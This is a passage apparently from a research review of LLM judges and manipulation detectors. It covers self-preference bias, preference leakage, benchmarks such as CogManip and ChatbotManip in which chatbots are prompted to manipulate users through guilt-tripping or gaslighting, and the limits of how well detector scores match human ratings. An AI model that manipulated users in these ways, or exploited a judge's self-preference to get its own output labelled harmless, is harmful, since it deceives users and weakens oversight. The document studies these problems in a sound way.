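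A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The bias appeared both with and without a list of scoring criteria.

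A model that writes and judges by the same standard will naturally rank its own work higher than others do, which can explain this result without anything like vanity. The same concern applies to GPT models that write emotional arguments and then label them.

Some of the bias towards a model's own answers in earlier studies was probably an artefact. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked how often the same judge chose another model's wrong answer. After this check, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of general requests, the apparent bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39% to 7%, but that of Gemma-2-9B fell only from 44% to 23%.

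In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements. The same models then scored the choices. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and severity and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Telling a judge that a selection was its own still raised the scores, whether or not it was true. This suggests that much of the bias in blind judging depends on writing style, which is plentiful in Ji and colleagues' arguments.

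The closest parallel to training a detector is preference leakage, in which a language model acting as a judge favours a small model because it was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

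Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for it. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is a fifth of that, or 20%. The score averages this excess over both students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral-7B, it fell as the generator and judge became less closely related:

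| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' text, but a small trained classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three generators a student had learned from. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was worse on subjective questions, which is a bad sign for manipulation detectors because people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

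### From preferences to strategy labels

These percentages don't apply directly to Ji and colleagues' detector. A high emotional score isn't praise, so there is no obvious reason a model would give its own text higher scores for emotion. Even if GPT-4o inflated every score for GPT-written text by the same amount, the rank correlations would stay the same, because GPT models wrote all the arguments. The inflation would show up only in a comparison of machine-written arguments with human ones.

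*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from language models that give yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. It used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was their own. In a test of computer code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so such mistakes were rare. On the simpler writing criteria, 11 of 12 judges favoured their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The bias was milder than when judges chose between two answers.

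Language models favour their own output even when judging commas and code, so there is little reason to think that clear definitions of "causal" or "moral" would remove the bias. But in those tests, passing a criterion still meant success, whereas a strategy label is neutral. With strategy labels, the more likely problem is that the writer and the labeller share a standard, so the model recognises an emotional argument most easily when it resembles the ones the model would write.

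Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, is a greater risk for a manipulation detector because "manipulative" is a criticism. In a medical test with subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that penalised an answer than on those that rewarded one. A model that labels its own conversations might therefore mark too many as non-manipulative, and a detector trained on those labels would learn to do the same. No one seems to have measured this directly.

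### A benchmark that scores manipulation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar arrangement to manipulation itself. The benchmark covers 15 manipulative techniques, including false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the 1,000 scenarios, and people screened them. In each scenario, a chatbot with a hidden goal talks for four turns to a user played by GPT-4o, which also scores each technique from 0 to 10. Testing 13 chatbots produced 13,000 scored dialogues. Yue and colleagues didn't train a detector on them, but someone easily could.

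The judge also rates how well the user resisted. This rating had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score, and Yue and colleagues conclude from this that stronger manipulation has more impact on the user. The correlation is weak evidence about how manipulation affects people. GPT-4o produced both numbers in the same reply. It also played the user, and its instructions gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the chatbot hit a weakness. The correlation is also between 65 averages, one for each chatbot in each of five kinds of scenario, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual dialogues.

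The judge's instructions also affect the scores. They tell it not to give a zero "lightly" and to count even one superfluous sentence of empathy as a possible sign of manipulation. These instructions may not distort comparisons between chatbots much, since they apply to all of them, but they make the scores a poor measure of how common manipulation is.

A judge related to one of the models it scores could also distort the comparisons. GPT-5.4 scored low, unlike the other highly capable models in the test, and Yue and colleagues suggest that better safety training may explain it. Another possible explanation is that the judge came from the same developer, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would be small between models so distantly related.

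People checked the manipulation scores, unlike the resistance rating. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 dialogues from six of the chatbots, with two annotators for each dialogue. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable and cite a very small p-value, but that is evidence only that the correlation isn't zero. At 0.459, the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The adjustment was sensible, because some annotators used far more of the scale than others, but it also removed any evidence about whether the judge scores too high overall.

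To choose the dialogues, the researchers ranked scenarios by how many techniques the judge had found and picked 300 that covered "different manipulation intensities and strategy combinations". If this gave them more extreme cases than a random sample would contain, it made agreement look better, because extremes are easier to tell apart. If the judge's scores were 1.5 times as spread out in the sample as in the full collection, a correlation of 0.459 in the sample would correspond to about 0.33 in the full collection, assuming a linear relation and constant scatter. If the researchers mostly picked scenarios with high scores, the spread would be narrower and agreement would look worse. With two-thirds of the full collection's spread in the sample, the correlation in the full collection would be about 0.61.

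The sample is poorly suited to estimating how often the judge missed manipulation. That estimate requires people to read enough of the dialogues that the judge rated as clean, but the judge's own scores determined how many of those they saw. A random sample would solve this, as would weighting the chosen scenarios to match the full collection.

### When imitation does no harm

None of this shows that the machine labels are wrong. If they are right, a small model that reproduces them gives right answers using little compute, and the origin of the labels doesn't matter.

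A detector can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If GPT-4o rates some arguments too high and others too low at random, a small model can't predict these errors and will tend to learn the average. This may have happened with Ji and colleagues' detector, though the difference is small. Its ratings of the empirical strategy had a correlation of 0.637 with human ratings, compared with 0.622 for GPT-4o's labels. Consistent errors don't average out. If GPT-4o regularly overlooks quiet emotional appeals, the detector will learn to overlook them too, and training it on more of GPT-4o's labels will reinforce the error.

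Human checks can show whether a detector does more than agree with a language model, because they test it against judgements that no model supplied. Ji and colleagues ran such a check, and its results are much better evidence for their detector than the correlations of around 0.9 with GPT-4o. But their participants read the finished arguments, so the check can't show how the detector would handle the drafts that the checking agent rejected. The developer could find out by keeping those drafts, having people label them and adding them to the test.

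### What a different labeller would change

One remedy is to have one company's model write the debates and another company's model label them. This would weaken the link between writing and labelling, since the debates would no longer contain the labeller's own stock phrases. The small leakage scores for distantly related models suggest that the gain could be substantial.

The other problems would remain. If the developer kept the same checking agent, it would still remove borderline arguments, and a checking agent from another company would instead remove the cases that were hard for it. The detector would still imitate its labeller, but the mistakes it copied would be different. If the new labeller also labelled the test set, the detector would still score better by repeating those mistakes. Labelling the test set with a third model would help, provided that its errors were different.

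*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that even two different kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), then gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above about 4.8. Five personas of a single model are probably equivalent to fewer independent judges than five models from different companies, because the personas' errors should be more alike.

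Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes by panels of models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. No panel can expose a mistake that all its members make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests that look for contradictions in models' answers, which can't detect an error that the models share and apply consistently.

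A modest number of human labels may help more than another model. Li and colleagues tried several ways to correct a biased judge. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias only from 17.8 to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

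## Do human readers agree with the machine's labels?

Human readers agree fairly well with the labels for rhetorical strategies. Ji and colleagues recruited 355 college-educated English speakers through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and had them rate arguments from the machine-written debates. Each person rated two passages from presidential debates and eight arguments picked at random from the final detector's test set. They answered four questions about each text, one per strategy, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

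Participants first had to pass a quiz. They read a definition and two examples of each strategy, then judged whether each of two further arguments used it. Anyone who made a mistake could try a second quiz with new arguments, and those who failed again could not continue. The quiz arguments came from the same sources as the examples in GPT-4o's instructions. The quiz therefore removed people who read the clear cases differently from the researchers. This screening is reasonable for testing whether labels fit a definition, but the remaining participants' judgments don't represent how the public reads arguments.

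Participants rated 728 synthetic arguments. Ji and colleagues kept the 587 that had at least three ratings and averaged the ratings for each. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's labels and these averages was 0.599 for emotional, 0.612 for causal, 0.622 for empirical and 0.716 for moral arguments. The detector's correlations with the averages were similar, ranging from 0.607 for causal to 0.729 for moral arguments.

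Training the detector to imitate GPT-4o more closely would therefore do little to increase its agreement with people, so a developer who wants more agreement needs better labels. The detector did somewhat better than GPT-4o on emotional arguments, scoring 0.644. This may be partly because GPT-4o's labels take only 21 values, so many arguments tie, while the detector can rank the tied arguments.

A difference in the instructions may have lowered agreement on emotional arguments. The participants' definition ended with the words "rather than relying on rational or moral appeals", which GPT-4o's definition left out. A participant who read an angry argument about injustice might have rated it moral and therefore not emotional, while GPT-4o could have rated it high on both.

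### Is GPT-4o the better annotator?

Ji and colleagues argue that language models label rhetorical strategies more reliably than people do, citing the participants' low agreement with one another. Kappa rose from 0.148 on the five-point scale to 0.281 with three answers (yes, uncertain and no) and 0.321 with two. Ji and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the fine scale rather than from different readings of the arguments.

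The rating scale explains only part of the disagreement. Ordinary kappa counts "probably yes" against "definitely yes" as a full disagreement, but even on the yes-or-no question of whether an argument uses a strategy, the participants' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

GPT-4o's five personas agreed with one another far better, with a kappa of 0.541 on five classes, 0.680 on three and 0.798 on two. But the personas are all copies of one model, so they can agree and still be wrong.

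Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately, playing the part of the poster. Their kappa with the posters' verdicts ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, and they agreed with one another considerably more. People might also have scored poorly, because predicting one stranger's change of mind is hard, but the result still shows that different models can share a standard that differs from the human one.

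Ji and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing GPT-4o with the human consensus. They left out one participant at a time and measured how well that person's ratings correlated with the average ratings of the others who had read the same argument. They then put a single GPT-4o annotator in the left-out person's place. The average correlation was 0.330 for a person and 0.514 for GPT-4o, which did better on all four strategies. A labeller that was consistent but wrong would fail this test, because the standard comes from people rather than from other copies of the model.

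### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

The detector's scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with GPT-4o's labels and about 0.6 with human ratings. The second correlation is lower at least partly because the human averages contain a lot of noise, which no detector can predict.

Suppose that any two participants' ratings of the same arguments correlate at 0.25. This value is an assumption, but a realistic one: if participants are interchangeable, the left-out correlation of 0.330 implies a value between about 0.22 and 0.26, depending on how many people rated each argument. The reliability of an average is the correlation one would expect between it and the average of another group of the same size. For *k* raters whose individual ratings correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

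reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5. The highest correlation a detector can be expected to reach with that average is the square root of the reliability, about 0.71. Even a detector that perfectly predicted what readers' judgments have in common would be expected to score no higher, because the rest of the variation comes from who happened to rate each argument.

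The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because many arguments had more than three ratings. If each of the 355 participants rated eight synthetic arguments, they supplied 2,840 ratings, and the 587 arguments the researchers kept had about 4.5 each. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for each strategy, estimated from that number and the strategy's left-out correlation. With three ratings per argument, each ceiling would be about 0.03 lower.

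| Strategy | One participant with the other participants | One GPT-4o annotator with the same consensus | GPT-4o's averaged labels with the human average | Detector with the human average | Estimated ceiling for the two columns before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.357 | 0.523 | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.77 |
| Empirical | 0.308 | 0.496 | 0.622 | 0.637 | 0.73 |
| Moral | 0.392 | 0.609 | 0.716 | 0.729 | 0.79 |
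| Emotional | 0.264 | 0.427 | 0.599 | 0.644 | 0.69 |

By this estimate, the detector reaches about 79% of the possible correlation for causal arguments, which have the most room for improvement, and 93% for emotional ones. GPT-4o's labels and the participants both appear to do worst on emotional arguments, but most of the shortfall there seems to come from the human ratings.

The same assumptions imply that one GPT-4o annotator tracks the participants' shared judgement about as well as the average of four or five participants. That supports Ji and colleagues' claim more strongly than their own comparison with a single person does. But the claim depends heavily on who the people are, because it is easy to outperform one online participant who has taken a short quiz when the participants hardly agree with one another.

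Trained readers can agree much more closely. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators judge 51 debates, most of them between a person and a language model. They noted, among other things, whether an argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and how strong the argument was. After a trial round that improved the instructions, their weighted kappa averaged 0.86 on these questions, but only 0.41 on who had won. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the 0.86 isn't directly comparable with Ji and colleagues' 0.148, but the gap is too large for partial credit alone to explain.

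The four models that de Wynter and Yuan tested did much worse against this standard. The highest weighted kappa was about 0.6, for GPT-4o on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and the lowest was zero. These models are old now, and the questions were not about rhetorical strategies. But a labeller that beats online participants could still do much worse than trained readers, and Ji and colleagues' study can't rule that out for GPT-4o.

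### Testing whether a model can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the left-out comparison into a formal test of whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. Suppose three readers rate an argument's emotional appeal 4, 4 and 2, and the model rates it 4. If the third reader is left out, the model wins because its rating is closer than that reader's to the remaining two. If the first reader is left out, the model and that reader gave the same rating, so the tie counts as a win for both.

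The test repeats this for every text and every reader. The model beats a reader if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the reader's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the readers.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. When the models judged emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities. The models often failed on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, which labelling manipulation would also require.

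Ji and colleagues' data don't suit this test, because its usual statistics need at least 30 texts per reader and their participants rated eight synthetic arguments each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports the same problem in a study where 288 annotators each judged ten pairs of texts. The researchers found the pass rate uninformative and reported only how often the model matched or beat the left-out person.

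*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that avoids the problem. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, picks three human ratings for each, and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the human panels. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. The test works without records of who gave which rating, and about 100 texts are often enough, so Ji and colleagues' 587 would do.

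Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any agreement for the model to preserve. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can give partial credit for near misses. The participants' kappa of 0.148 on five classes is too low, though an alpha with partial credit might come close to the threshold. The yes-or-no ratings are a safer choice for the test. If their alpha is also about 0.32, the test would allow disagreement to rise from 0.68 to about 0.75, so the mixed panels would need an agreement of at least about 0.25. GPT-4o would probably pass, since it matched the other participants better than a typical participant did.

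A pass would justify using GPT-4o in place of one more participant of the same kind, but it wouldn't show that the participants were right. If both GPT-4o and the participants mistook a confident tone for evidence, the mixed panels would still agree very well. A pass on rhetorical strategies also wouldn't show that GPT-4o could replace a participant in labeling manipulation. When Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across 20 datasets, the result depended mainly on the task. Only 35% of the combinations they tried passed with the default prompt, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each model.

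Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher can make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. They also warn that a useless model can pass when most items have the same label. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score for consistency with the source, so a model that always gave the top score would have tied with them most of the time and passed. Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversations, so a labeller that never flagged anything could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels, which would reduce this problem.

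Labels that pass such a test can still mislead a researcher who uses them to compare groups of texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even with the best models' labels, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time, more often from missing a real difference than from finding a false one. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, but someone who tried several models and prompts could make 94% of non-existent effects look significant.

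The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions, so high human agreement on a kind of manipulation wouldn't by itself make machine labels safe for research on it. When they used 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Researchers can also use a small human-labelled sample to correct the machine labels, but they then miss more real effects.

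### When people label machine-written manipulation

Models wrote the conversations in the *ChatbotManip* dataset, and people labelled them for manipulation. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write conversations between a user and a chatbot that steers the user towards a particular choice, such as paying for a faster airport queue. Some prompts named one of seven tactics, including guilt-tripping, gaslighting and peer pressure. Others told the chatbot only to be persuasive, or to be helpful.

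Seven people then read 553 conversations, after a screening test on the definitions and on difficult English. On a seven-point scale, they rated how far they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative and that it had used each tactic. They found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate, 10% of those where it was told to be helpful, and 75% of those where it was told only to persuade. A developer who used the prompts as labels and counted "persuasive" as harmless would have trained a detector to classify many manipulative conversations as harmless.

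Three people read each of 100 conversations so that the researchers could measure how well the readers agreed with each other. On whether the chatbot was manipulative in general, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected by how common each label is, was 0.80. Agreement on individual tactics was lower, with alphas from 0.17 for negging (making someone feel inadequate so that they comply) to 0.59 for peer pressure.

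The readers also agreed more about manipulation, a contested concept, than Ji and colleagues' participants did about rhetorical strategies. This may be because the readers were few and carefully screened, and many of the conversations were easy to judge. The prompts had asked for either open manipulation or plain help. The readers' alpha of 0.61 is close to what Wang and colleagues' student annotators reached on film dialogues, but it doesn't show that people would agree as well on subtler conversations.

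Contro and colleagues used the human labels to compare small trained classifiers with general models used zero-shot. Each classifier made eight yes-or-no predictions per conversation, one for manipulation in general and one for each tactic. The best small classifier combined BERT, a 2018 language model that encoded each sentence, with a simple network that processed the sentences in order. It was trained on only about 440 conversations at a time.

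| Detector | Average F1 over all eight labels | F1 for manipulation in general |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| BERT with a sequence network, trained | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Contro and colleagues call the two comparable, which is true of their average scores. But the trained classifier did better on gaslighting, guilt-tripping and fear, and much worse on peer pressure and on favours that create a sense of obligation. Two other small classifiers averaged 0.48 and 0.52, below every general model in the test.

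Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly better at judging simply whether a chatbot is manipulative. The small classifier's F1 of 0.81 is about what a detector would get by flagging every conversation. The counts for the three kinds of prompt imply that people judged about two-thirds of the conversations manipulative, which would give such a detector an F1 of about 0.80. Current general models are stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a small classifier trained on so few conversations would now probably fall further behind.

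Noisy labels limit these scores too. The dataset has 719 reviews of 553 conversations, so at least 387 conversations had only one reader. If that reader's judgement of a tactic was unusual, a detector that agreed with most people would be marked wrong. Contro and colleagues don't consider any of their detectors ready for real oversight, because they expect too many false alarms.

### Error or a real difference between readers

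The ceiling estimated earlier treats every difference between participants as noise. Some differences surely are, since people skim, misread questions and press the wrong button. But people can also differ in lasting ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studies annotators who judged how pairs of sentences relate. They differed in how often they used each label and in which other annotators they tended to agree with. The paper explains this as disagreement that has a structure specific to each annotator and doesn't come only from ambiguous texts.

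Other disagreement arises because some categories are similar. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a language model labelled conversations about charitable donations using 41 persuasion strategies. An expert who reviewed 100 of its labels accepted 84, and most of the other 16 involved similar strategies, such as an appeal to emotion and an appeal to empathy. When the researchers reduced the strategies to three broad groups and compared the model's labels with labels people had assigned independently, agreement was more modest, with a kappa of 0.507. This may be partly because accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted.

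Ji and colleagues can't distinguish these kinds of disagreement, because each participant rated only a few arguments and there is no sign that anyone rated the same argument twice. Having participants rate the same arguments again a few weeks later would help separate noise, where a reader's answers change, from consistent unusual answers, which reflect a different view or a different understanding of the scale. With more arguments per person, the researchers could also have adjusted for participants who rate everything high, as Yue and colleagues did for their annotators.

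GPT-4o's personas reproduced little of the variety among human readers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, warns that language models' judgements understate human disagreement and that simulating annotators with personas has serious limits. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that a model can choose the emotion label most people would choose without reproducing how divided they are.

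Losing that information does little harm in a study of trends in political rhetoric, because the researcher wants to know about the average reader. It does more harm when the goal is to detect manipulation. Calderon and colleagues note that when people label hate speech, often only one sensitive annotator recognises the offensive content, and that this person frequently comes from an underrepresented group. Similarly, someone who has lived with a controlling partner might recognise a threat in a message that two other readers find affectionate. A majority vote would label that message harmless, and a detector trained on the vote would learn to let such messages through. A developer can keep that information by training the detector to predict what share of readers would call a message manipulative, and by including people with relevant experience among those readers.

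## Does the detector work on what people say and write?

Ji and colleagues' detector of rhetorical strategies agrees with human readers nearly as well on presidential debates as it does on machine-written arguments. There is much weaker evidence that it works on charity appeals and other everyday requests. Detectors trained on machine-written text normally lose some accuracy on human text, because people and language models argue differently. A systematic difference between the text a detector learned from and the text it has to judge is called a distribution gap.

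### How people and models argue

Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Argues Differently*, compared human and language-model replies to 13,498 posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. For each post, they took the human replies with the most and the fewest votes, and one reply each from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The human replies date from before chatbots, so none of them is machine-written. They scored every reply on 301 linguistic features, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and used trained classifiers to score it on 27 measures of argument quality.

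The models' replies scored higher than people's for cogency, justification and explicit respect, and used more words associated with anticipation and trust. People expressed more negative emotion, asked for reasons more often and referred to other people far more. They also used a more varied vocabulary, measured as the ratio of distinct words to all words. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, so some of the difference may be due to length.

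One post claimed that atheists in Western countries face no real persecution. A human reply mentioned an atheist co-worker and an Arkansas rule about belief in God and liquor licences. A model's reply to the same post said that discrimination "still exists in many parts of the world" and listed legal repercussions, ostracism and violence.

The models' replies also resembled one another. When two models replied to the same post, the argument-quality scores of their replies had an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between a model's reply and a human one was 0.25 for the most popular human replies and 0.20 for the least popular.

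These three models are old, and Dönmez and colleagues used only one prompt. But *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in essays. Models tend to open with a direct claim and move quickly to proposals, and they often reuse general, hedged points where people prefer concrete ones. Still, crowd workers in *I understand your perspective* (2025) found the models' counterarguments more agreeable than human ones and consistently preferred them.

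### What a detector can learn by mistake

Dönmez and colleagues used these differences to train a logistic regression, a very simple model that adds up weighted features, to tell human replies from machine-written ones. It was right 99.3% of the time with all the features and 98.1% with the argument-quality scores alone. On a separate, harder benchmark, where models continued a human text from its first 30 words, the method reached 88% on ChangeMyView comments using only linguistic features.

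Suppose a developer trains a manipulation detector on manipulative messages written by a chatbot, with ordinary human messages as the harmless examples. The detector could classify about 99% of them correctly by recognising machine prose, without learning anything about manipulation. The developer wouldn't notice the mistake by testing it on messages from the same collection. In use, the detector would miss manipulative messages written by people and flag honest ones written by chatbots.

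Ji and colleagues avoided this problem because language models wrote both the arguments that use a strategy and the arguments that avoid it, so recognising machine prose doesn't help to tell them apart. But their detector could still learn how a model uses each strategy and miss other ways of using it. One of their published empirical arguments includes the claim that "research has shown" the benefits of acupuncture, and another cites a study in *The Lancet*. Their definition of empirical also covers anecdotes, so the story about the co-worker in Arkansas counts too. A detector that had learned to look for studies and percentages would rate that story too low.

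Emotional arguments carry a similar risk. If models avoid negative emotion, their emotional arguments may contain plenty of pity and hope but little contempt or sarcasm. A detector trained on them would then have few examples of the angry language common in human quarrels.

### Presidential debates

To test for such problems, Ji and colleagues also asked their 355 participants to rate passages from US presidential debates held between 2000 and 2012. Of the 182 passages, 147 received at least three ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between the detector's scores and the average human ratings for each kind of text.

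| Strategy | Machine-written arguments | Presidential debates |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| Empirical | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Moral | 0.729 | 0.618 |
| Emotional | 0.644 | 0.567 |

The average falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. With 147 passages, a correlation near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The fall for moral arguments is just about large enough to be real, but the other differences could be chance. Since human ratings are noisy, even a perfect detector would score well below 1.

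The detector's correlations did not drop sharply on speech by Barack Obama or George W. Bush, as we would expect if it relied mainly on a model's stock phrases. This is the best evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to text written by language models.

Presidential debates are also one of the easiest tests of the detector on human language. The training data simulated political debates, and many of its topics, such as universal health care, also come up in real ones. Candidates prepare their answers and mostly speak in full sentences. The main difference is probably length. The training arguments averaged 63 words, while a candidate may speak for a minute or more and use several strategies.

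The source of the remaining errors is hard to determine. GPT-4o didn't label the debate passages, so there is no way to check whether the detector reproduced GPT-4o's mistakes or made new ones because the passages came from people rather than a language model.

Ji and colleagues then used the detector to score 3,307 arguments from debates between 1960 and 2020. They found that candidates had moved from causal and empirical arguments towards emotional and moral ones by 0.0025 points a year on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.11 points over the 44 years from 1976 to 2020. The shift may well be real, but the human ratings cover only four of the thirteen elections. If political speech has changed in other ways since 1960, the detector's errors may have changed too, and that would look like a trend.

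They also conclude that both parties relied far more on emotional than on empirical arguments, with an average gap of 0.277. The rank correlations don't support this conclusion. They show that the detector can order passages by how emotional they are and, separately, by how empirical they are, but not that a score of 0.6 means the same amount on both scales. A detector that rated every passage 0.3 too high for emotion would have the same correlations, and that error could create the whole gap.

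The differences between the parties are easier to defend, because both parties' scores are on the same scale. But the differences are small, between 0.021 and 0.036, and slight errors in how the detector scores one party's favourite phrases could account for them.

### Charity appeals, petitions and requests

Ji and colleagues also ran the detector on human texts that other researchers had labelled. Those researchers used different categories, so the team picked the closest label for each of its own strategies. It then compared the detector's average scores for texts with and without that label. All nine differences were statistically significant.

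As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a labelled text above an unlabelled one, assuming the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Strategy | Human text | Label | Difference in average score | Illustrative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Presidential debates | Slippery slope | 0.409 | 0.88 |
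| Causal | Presidential debates | False cause | 0.193 | 0.71 |
| Causal | Charity appeals | Logical appeal | 0.047 | 0.55 |
| Empirical | Charity appeals | Credibility | 0.147 | 0.66 |
| Empirical | Presidential debates | Appeal to authority | 0.100 | 0.61 |
| Empirical | Rental and pizza requests | Evidence | 0.059 | 0.57 |
| Emotional | Presidential debates | Appeal to emotion | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Emotional | Charity appeals | Personal story | 0.160 | 0.67 |
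| Moral | Online petitions | Moral emotion | 0.225 | 0.74 |

A significant difference between averages doesn't show that a detector can sort individual texts. Men are taller than women on average, for example, but height is an unreliable guide to a person's sex. Significance depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.25, about 610 texts in each group are enough to make a difference of 0.047 significant at the 0.001 level.

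Suppose someone ran that detector on equal numbers of charity appeals with and without a logical appeal, and flagged every text that scored above the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. This would classify about 54% of the texts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. For slippery slopes, the same method would classify about 79% correctly.

The AUROC is the average scores' difference, *d*, compared with their spread, σ:

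AUROC = Φ(*d* / (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the standard deviation were only 0.15, the AUROC would be 0.59 for logical appeals and 0.97 for slippery slopes. We can't tell from the published averages which standard deviation is closer to the truth. Reporting the AUROC itself, or precision and recall, would have answered the question directly.

The labels may explain some of the small differences. The debate collection applies "appeal to authority" to statements that name an authority without giving relevant evidence, so there is some reason for a detector of empirical arguments to score those statements low. The "personal story" label counts as emotional in this test, although an anecdote is also empirical under the team's definition.

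Ji and colleagues conclude that the detector works best on text that resembles a debate. The causal results fit that conclusion, but the empirical results don't, because the difference for credibility in charity appeals is larger than the difference for appeals to authority in debates. Because the labels differ in every collection, the effect of the setting is hard to separate from the effect of the category.

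The detector gives high causal scores to two fallacies, slippery slopes and false causes, because they have the form of a causal argument. A sound prediction should also score high, so a high score is not a sign of manipulation.

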